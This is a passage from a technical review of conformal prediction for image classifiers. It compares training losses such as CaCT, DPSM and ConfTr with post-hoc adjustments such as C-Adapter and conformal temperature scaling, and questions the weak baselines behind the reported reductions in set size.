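| DPSM | 2.81 | 5.00 | 4.21 |
| CaCT | 2.56 | 4.99 | 3.03 |

CaCT's advantage is greatest on the long-tailed data, where its reasoning applies most directly. Its sets there are 28% smaller than DPSM's and 64% smaller than those from cross-entropy training. On ImageNet, where the classes are nearly balanced, CaCT and DPSM produce sets of nearly equal size. CaCT also makes coverage more even on the long-tailed data, reducing the average gap between classes from 6.9 points under cross-entropy to 4.5. On the balanced CIFAR-100 data, DPSM has a smaller gap than CaCT, 3.7 points against 4.2.

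In the same experiments, focal loss had no consistent effect on set size, a question the earlier comparisons of confidence calibration had left open. With LAC, it enlarged the CIFAR-100 sets from 3.41 labels to 4.05 and barely changed the ImageNet sets. With APS, it left the CIFAR-100 sets unchanged at 5.5 labels and shrank the ImageNet sets from 7.21 to 5.52. Discouraging high confidence therefore doesn't always enlarge APS sets, although label smoothing and mixup did enlarge them.

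### Each paper's own method usually wins

DPSM gave the smallest sets in 10 of 12 comparisons in its own paper, and the rank-weighted loss did so in 11 of 12 in its own. CaCT gave the smallest sets on all four long-tailed datasets under LAC and on four of the five others. One exception is APS on ImageNet, where DPSM's sets averaged 4.56 labels and CaCT's 5.01.

ConfTr's results have varied widely depending on who ran it. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, the version with a classification loss shrank the CIFAR-100 sets by 2%. In Correia and colleagues' experiments, ConfTr enlarged them by two thirds. In the CaCT comparison it enlarged them by 40%, although it helped on ImageNet. Part of this variation comes from whether the experiments retrained a last layer or trained from scratch. Tuning may also contribute, because ConfTr has many settings and researchers have more reason to tune their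 own method than a competitor's.

The main CaCT comparison includes only the simple Fano bound from Correia and colleagues, which did much worse on CIFAR-100 than their other two bounds in their own tests. Results for the other two appear only in an appendix. The cross-entropy networks in these comparisons also have larger sets than some in other studies, which affects how meaningful the reductions are. The next section examines this.

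### Training at one error level and testing at another

Most of these losses need an error level during training, but the user may later want a different one. The uniform-score loss avoids this problem in principle, because uniform scores are ideal at every level, and the rank-weighted loss uses no error level. Correia and colleagues and the CaCT paper both report results for networks trained for 99% coverage and then calibrated for lower targets. The table gives average LAC set sizes on standard CIFAR-100 for the model-based Fano bound and on long-tailed CIFAR-100 for CaCT.

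| Coverage target at test time | Cross-entropy | Model-based Fano | Change | Cross-entropy, long-tailed | CaCT, long-tailed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (as in training) | 19.70 | 14.61 | −26% | 16.93 | 12.08 | −29% |
| 95% | 6.11 | 5.24 | −14% | 12.54 | 7.21 | −43% |
| 90% | 3.02 | 2.88 | −5% | 8.30 | 3.03 | −64% |

For the model-based bound, the reduction in set size shrinks quickly as the coverage target moves away from the one used in training. With APS, the sets were 17% smaller than with cross-entropy at a 99% target but 22% larger at 90%. Correia and colleagues suggest that the network may have adapted too closely to the 99% level, or that lower targets are easier and leave less room for improvement.

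CaCT's gain, by contrast, was largest at the coverage target furthest from the one used in training. This is probably because CaCT improves the network's handling of rare classes overall, which would help at any level. Its top-1 accuracy was among the highest of the methods compared. On the same data, ConfTr produced larger sets than cross-entropy training at 99%, the level it trained for (20.34 labels against 16.93), but slightly smaller sets at 95% and 90%.

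## Retraining compared with adjusting a finished model

Most evaluations of conformal training compare one training loss with another. Developers can also leave the network unchanged and use methods that take less compute, such as changing the scoring rule, fitting a temperature or adding a small correction after the last layer. Retraining is worth the extra compute only if it does better than these methods and its gains persist when the starting network is already good.

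### A test of ConfTr at a 90% target

In *C-Adapter*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran ConfTr with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. (This is not the Liu group that studied adversarial training.) They trained the whole network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet they retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, for 240 steps. They varied λ, the weight on the size loss, and compared each result with an ordinary network.

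Accuracy fell steadily as λ rose, and so did the share of images whose correct label was among the top two, three or five. LAC sets grew at every λ tested. On CIFAR-100, APS and RAPS sets shrank up to a certain λ and then grew again. On ImageNet the benefit was marginal.

The test puts ConfTr at a slight disadvantage because the model was trained for 99% coverage but measured at 90%, and gains can shrink when the two levels differ. Stutz and colleagues measured their reductions in LAC set size at 99%, so their results don't conflict with these.

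Liu and colleagues blame the lost accuracy, and they prove a lower bound on set size to support this. Let acc_J be the share of images whose correct label ranks in the top J. If acc_J is below the target coverage, then

E|C(X)| ≥ (J + 1)(1 − α) − J · acc_J

A set containing a label ranked below J must also contain the top J labels, which puts a minimum on the average set size. With J = 1 and a 90% target, the minimum is 1.8 minus the accuracy, so a network with 80% accuracy needs at least 1.0 labels per image on average. This minimum explains little of the growth in set size, because losing three points of accuracy raises it by only 0.03 labels and real sets are well above it. For a DenseNet-121 with 74.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the minimum is 1.06 labels, while its LAC sets average more than 2.4.

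### Reshaping the logits without reordering the labels

C-Adapter, an alternative to retraining, freezes the network and trains one small layer on its outputs. The layer can change how far apart the logits are but not their order, so top-1 and top-5 accuracy stay the same.

1. Sort the logits from largest to smallest and compute the gap between each one and the next.
2. Feed the network's outputs through a linear layer that returns one number per rank, and squash each number to between 0 and 1.
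3. Multiply the square root of each gap by the number for its rank.
4. Add up the results from the lowest rank to the highest, which gives a new sorted list, and return each value to its label.
5. Add the original outputs back in.

Every new gap is positive if the old one was, and zero if the old one was zero, so no two labels can swap places. Take the three highest logits of the skin lesion used earlier, 3.0 for melanoma, 2.6 for the mole and 0.8 for the keratosis. The gaps are 0.4 and 1.8. If the layer returns 0.9 and 0.1, the gaps become 0.4 + 0.57, or 0.97, and 1.8 + 0.13, or 1.93. Melanoma's lead over the mole more than doubles, while the mole's lead over the keratosis hardly changes. (The actual implementation applies a softmax to the logits first, which this example omits.)

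A temperature would stretch both gaps by one factor, the same for every image. The adapter's numbers depend on the image, so it can change which images count as uncertain, which might improve LAC. It also has more parameters, since its linear layer has about 10,000 weights for 100 classes and a million for 1,000. Fitting that many weights would normally risk overfitting, but Zeng and colleagues found that preserving the label order removed nearly all the coverage error from tuning such a layer on the calibration data (see the section on the guarantee).

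The layer trains on the network's own training images, and on ImageNet it came close to its best result within 50 training steps. It needs only the network's outputs, so a developer could fit it to a model behind an online service that returns those outputs.

### A loss that covers every error level

ConfTr's size loss is defined for one error level. Liu and colleagues instead train the adapter to separate the scores of true pairs, where an image has its own label, from those of random pairs, where the label is drawn at random from all K. The loss is the probability that a true pair scores as badly as a random pair, or worse.

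Minimising this probability is the same as minimising the average set size over all error levels. For a fixed threshold q, the expected set size is K times the probability that a random pair scores at or below q. The threshold for error level α is the score that a share 1 − α of true pairs fall at or below. If α runs evenly from 0 to 1, the thresholds therefore follow the same distribution as the scores of true pairs. Averaging over α is then the same as drawing a true pair at random and using its score as the threshold:

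average over α of E|C(X)| = K · P(score of random pair ≤ score of true pair)

The argument assumes that the scores have a smooth distribution. With 100 classes and a probability of 0.02, the sets contain two labels on average over all error levels. As in ConfTr, training replaces the hard step in this probability with a smooth curve.

The equivalence applies to an average over all levels, so it doesn't guarantee smaller sets at any single α. The average gives 50% coverage the same weight as 90%, and the strictest levels each contribute the most because their sets are so large. A network could improve on this average and still have larger sets at the target a user needs. In practice, training with this loss did well at several targets. The table compares LAC sets for a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet when the adapter is trained with this loss and with ConfTr's size loss at a 99% target.

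| Coverage target | No adapter | Adapter, ConfTr's size loss | Adapter, separation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4.35 | 4.26 | 4.27 |
| 95% | 5.66 | 5.33 | 5.35 |
| 98% | 15.91 | 17.44 | 15.01 |
| 99% | 33.84 | 43.16 | 30.31 |

At 94% and 95% coverage, the two losses perform equally well. At 99%, the level ConfTr's size loss was trained for, that loss makes sets 28% larger than with no adapter, while the separation loss makes them 10% smaller. The size loss evidently can perform poorly even when it cannot harm the label order. A likely cause is the noisy threshold discussed earlier, since at 99% very few scores in a batch of 256 images determine the threshold.

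Liu and colleagues also tried the separation loss without the adapter on CIFAR-100, both by training a whole network from scratch and by retraining only the last layer. Both versions lost 3% to 5% in accuracy, and only the adapter shrank the LAC sets. This is some evidence that preserving the order matters more than the choice of loss. However, the from-scratch version is a weak comparison because it was trained on the separation loss alone, without cross-entropy to train it to classify.

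### Adapted APS against untouched LAC

On ImageNet at a 90% coverage target, the adapter cut the average APS set of a DenseNet-121 from 9.21 labels to 2.86. The table shows the APS results beside those for LAC from the same experiments.

| Network | LAC, untouched | LAC, adapted | APS, untouched | APS, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 7.23 | 2.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 9.21 | 2.86 |
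| DenseNet-161 | 1.89 | 1.82 | 6.82 | 2.33 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.87 | 1.85 | 8.92 | 2.32 |
| CLIP (zero-shot) | 3.33 | 3.25 | 13.24 | 3.94 |

LAC with no tuning gives smaller sets than APS with the adapter on all five networks. Dabah and Tirer measured 2.73 labels for LAC on an untuned DenseNet-121, which is also below 2.86. A user who wants small sets can therefore get them by changing one line of the scoring rule. The adapter reduces LAC's average set size over the five networks from 2.29 labels to 2.23.

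The reduction in LAC set size is larger in harder settings. At 95% coverage on CIFAR-100, the average LAC set shrank by 12%, from 4.59 labels to 4.05. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs on which networks do worse, an adapter trained on the original ImageNet images shrank the average set by 8% at a 90% target. The ConfTr paper reported similar reductions at 99% coverage. The adapter trains in minutes and does not reduce accuracy.

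A user might still want APS for its more even coverage. Whether the adapted version keeps that evenness is uncertain, because the small APS sets depend on when training stops. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the calibration images and kept the version of the adapter that gave the smallest sets on them. When they instead trained until the loss settled, the average APS set for the DenseNet-121 shrank only from 9.39 labels to 7.80. They measured evenness for this second version, but not for the adapter with sets of 2.86 labels. Averaged over the networks, the worst deviation from 90% coverage among groups of sets of similar size improved from 6.5 points to 4.4. The average gap between classes stayed at 6.6 points, of which about 5 would arise by chance with 20 test images per class.

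### Choosing the temperature for set size

Temperature scaling normally picks the temperature that gives the most accurate confidence, and this usually enlarges APS sets. Xi and colleagues propose ConfTS, conformal temperature scaling, which fits the same single number with small sets as the aim. The ideal set for an image would stop exactly at its true label, which happens when the threshold equals the true label's own score. Their loss is the squared distance between the two:

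loss = (τ(t) − s(x, y, t))²

Here τ(t) is the conformal threshold at temperature t, and s is the APS score of the true label, including that label's full probability. If the true label scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.95, the loss is 0.12. If a lower temperature moves the score to 0.80 and the threshold to 0.97, the loss falls to 0.03. The method fits t on held-out images, using half to compute the threshold and half to compute the loss. It then calibrates on new images, so the coverage guarantee holds.

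The fitted temperatures on ImageNet were between 0.48 and 0.79, which sharpens the network's output, whereas ordinary calibration softens it. At a 90% coverage target, the average APS set shrank from 9.27 labels to 4.75 for a DenseNet-121 and from 14.64 to 2.32 for a vision transformer (ViT-B-16). Across six networks, the reduction was about 55%.

However, the loss goes to zero as the temperature approaches zero, because every label's APS score approaches one and so does the threshold. This is a flaw, since rounding makes the sets large at such temperatures. The fitted temperatures must therefore be local minima or the points where the optimiser stopped, rather than the loss's overall minimum.

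Xi and colleagues compared their loss with ConfTr's size loss by using each to fit the same adjustments to finished networks. The table shows the average size of APS prediction sets on ImageNet at a 90% coverage target. Without adjustment, the sets averaged 9.06 classes for the ResNet-50 and 11.73 for the VGG-16.

| Adjustment | ResNet-50, ConfTS loss | ResNet-50, ConfTr loss | VGG-16, ConfTS loss | VGG-16, ConfTr loss |
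|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 4.79 | 8.86 | 6.06 | 9.82 |
| Platt scaling | 2.57 | 2.66 | 3.73 | 4.19 |
| Vector scaling (per class) | 4.56 | 4.47 | 7.02 | 6.76 |

ConfTS is far better with a single temperature, slightly better with Platt scaling and slightly worse with vector scaling. This compares two losses for post-hoc tuning and does not test conformal training, which changes the network. The comparison of losses is also hard to interpret. Platt scaling, as the paper writes it, reduces to a temperature, yet it reached 2.57 labels while the temperature reached 4.79. If the code matches the formula, the fitted temperature was far from the best one, and trying twenty values on held-out images would have found a better one without a loss function. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that such a search is possible, but note that it does not extend to adjustments with many parameters.

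There is no evidence that the APS sets in any of these results for the ResNet-50 or the DenseNet-121 are better than LAC sets. The smallest APS sets for the DenseNet-121 average 3.17 labels, compared with 2.42 and 2.73 in the two measurements of LAC without any adjustment. Dabah and Tirer also found that lowering the temperature tends to make APS coverage less even across classes. Xi and colleagues say that ConfTS may not improve conditional coverage and that their analysis does not extend to LAC. ConfTS therefore suits someone who must use APS and finds its sets too large.

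### The networks behind the gains from retraining

Post-hoc methods have been applied to strong networks, usually pretrained ones with published weights. The networks that the conformal training papers start from look much weaker. The table lists average LAC set sizes at a 90% coverage target, and the last column gives the result of each paper's proposed method.

| Dataset | Network and source | Ordinary training | Conformal training |
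|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 or 50, *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* | 3.31 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 (94.6% accurate), Dabah and Tirer | 0.91 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 or 50, *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* | 3.41 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Shi and colleagues | 3.39 | 2.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, Shi and colleagues | 2.59 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 (80.9%), Dabah and Tirer | 1.62 | – |
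| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 (76.1%), Dabah and Tirer | 2.13 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121, Liu and colleagues | 1.72 | – |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* | 5.87 | 4.99 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 (74.4%), Dabah and Tirer | 2.73 | – |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 (78.3%), Dabah and Tirer | 1.95 | – |

On every dataset, ordinary networks in the post-hoc studies have smaller sets than the conformally trained ones. The papers split the data differently, and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet averages 2.42 labels in one study and 2.73 in another, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The gap between 5.87 labels for conformal training and about 2 for ordinary networks is much larger.

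Architecture does not explain the large sets in the CaCT experiments. The CIFAR experiments used ResNets of ordinary depth, with the first layer adapted to small images, and trained them for 200 epochs. Dabah and Tirer's ResNet-50 is the same kind of network. The ImageNet experiments began with the standard pretrained ResNet-50, which is about 76% accurate, and the conformal methods trained a new last layer on its features. With the original last layer, those features give LAC sets of roughly two labels. Even a ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy averaged 3.64 labels in the study that introduced RAPS, well below CaCT's 4.99.

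The MNIST figures show the problem most clearly because both studies used a linear model. Stutz and colleagues' ordinary classifier was 92.4% accurate, and its sets averaged 2.23 labels at 99% coverage. The ordinary classifier in the CaCT comparison averaged 2.96 labels at 90%. A given network's LAC sets can only grow as the coverage target rises, so Stutz and colleagues' model must average fewer than 2.23 labels at 90%. It probably averages about one, since its top answer alone is right more than 90% of the time. CaCT reduced the average in its comparison to 2.14, which is still more than a plain linear model should need.

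The CIFAR-10 baseline's average of 3.31 labels suggests that its network had low accuracy. In Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, an overfitted network that was 68% accurate on undamaged images averaged 3.30 labels on them, at 92% coverage. Those experiments used the APS scoring rule, so the comparison is rough, but an average of more than three labels out of ten is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy.

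Shi and colleagues trained for 40 epochs on CIFAR-100, compared with 200 for Liu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues' largest gains come from small datasets. On Caltech-101, which has only 4,310 training images, a DenseNet's average set size fell from 3.50 labels to 0.90. At 90% coverage, sets averaging 0.90 labels have no room for wrong ones, so the retrained network must rank the correct label first for about 90% of images. The ordinary network is almost certainly much less accurate. DPSM's size term ignores which label is correct, so it is very unlikely to have taught the network to recognise the objects. It may have acted as a regulariser on a network with too little data, or the ordinary training run may have been poor.

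The fungi subset of iNaturalist has 341 species and about 45 training images for each. The DenseNet's prediction sets averaged 95 labels with ordinary training and 61 with DPSM, both too large to be much use. A pretrained model is the obvious alternative when data is this scarce. On a different fine-grained task, classifying flower species, Fillioux and colleagues reduced CLIP's sets to about 1.1 labels using four labelled images per class.

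Within each paper, the conformal loss usually did better than cross-entropy under similar conditions, but these baselines leave it in doubt whether the percentage gains would carry over to a well-trained network. CaCT removed an average of 0.86 labels from the CIFAR-10 sets, but the 94.6% accurate ResNet-50 has only about 0.01 wrong labels per image to remove. On ImageNet, CaCT removed 0.88 labels, while a normally trained DenseNet-121 starts with sets more than three labels smaller. There is more room for improvement at stricter coverage targets, where even good networks have large sets. A fair test there would start from a well-trained network, calibrate every method at the same error level, report accuracy beside set size, and include LAC with and without an adapter.

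### Where retraining can do more

If a network ranks the correct label 27th, a prediction set that contains it must also contain the 26 labels ranked above it. Temperature scaling and order-preserving adapters cannot change this because they preserve every ranking. Retraining can change the rankings, so in principle it could reduce set size further. So far, however, training with losses that penalize set size has often made rankings worse. CaCT may be an exception, since its accuracy was among the highest of the conformal methods.

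Retraining can also give control over particular classes, which Stutz and colleagues partly achieved by weighting the loss. Temperature scaling with a single temperature adjusts every class in the same way. Calibrating each class separately sets the coverage for that class, but it does not control which wrong labels appear in the set with the right one.

Rare classes give the strongest case for retraining. In *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, the training images for CIFAR-100 became progressively more unbalanced. The LAC sets at a 90% target were:

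| Images in the smallest class, as a share of the largest | Cross-entropy | DPSM | CaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.41 | 2.81 | 2.56 |
| 80% | 4.25 | 3.15 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 7.54 | 3.72 | 2.88 |
| 10% | 8.30 | 4.21 | 3.03 |

With cross-entropy the sets more than doubled, and with CaCT they grew by 18%. The same pattern held on unbalanced versions of the other image datasets. On the long-tailed ImageNet, for example, sets fell from 9.25 labels to 4.99. All the methods in a row use the same data and kind of network, so this comparison is more informative than the ones across papers. Oddly, most of the growth under cross-entropy comes between 80% and 50%, a mild imbalance, with little more when the smallest class shrinks to a tenth, which suggests that the cross-entropy runs were unstable.

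The comparison omits a correction that takes little compute. The class proportions differ between training and use, but the distribution of images within each class does not. Bayes' rule therefore gives the right adjustment, which is to divide each probability by the class's share of the training data and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a common class had 500 training images and a rare one 50, and a new image fits both equally well. A network with accurate probabilities for its training data would give the common class 0.91 and the rare one 0.09, and a LAC cut-off of 0.20 would exclude the rare label. After the correction, both have 0.50 and enter the set.

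This adjustment adds a separate fixed number to each class's logit, so unlike a temperature it can reorder the labels. It needs no retraining or extra labelled images, only the number of training images in each class. It would not help if the network had learned poor features for the rare classes from so few examples, and CaCT could still have an advantage in that case. The CaCT experiments compared it only with cross-entropy, focal loss and other conformal losses, so they don't show how much of the reduction from 8.30 labels to 3.03 a simple correction would have achieved.
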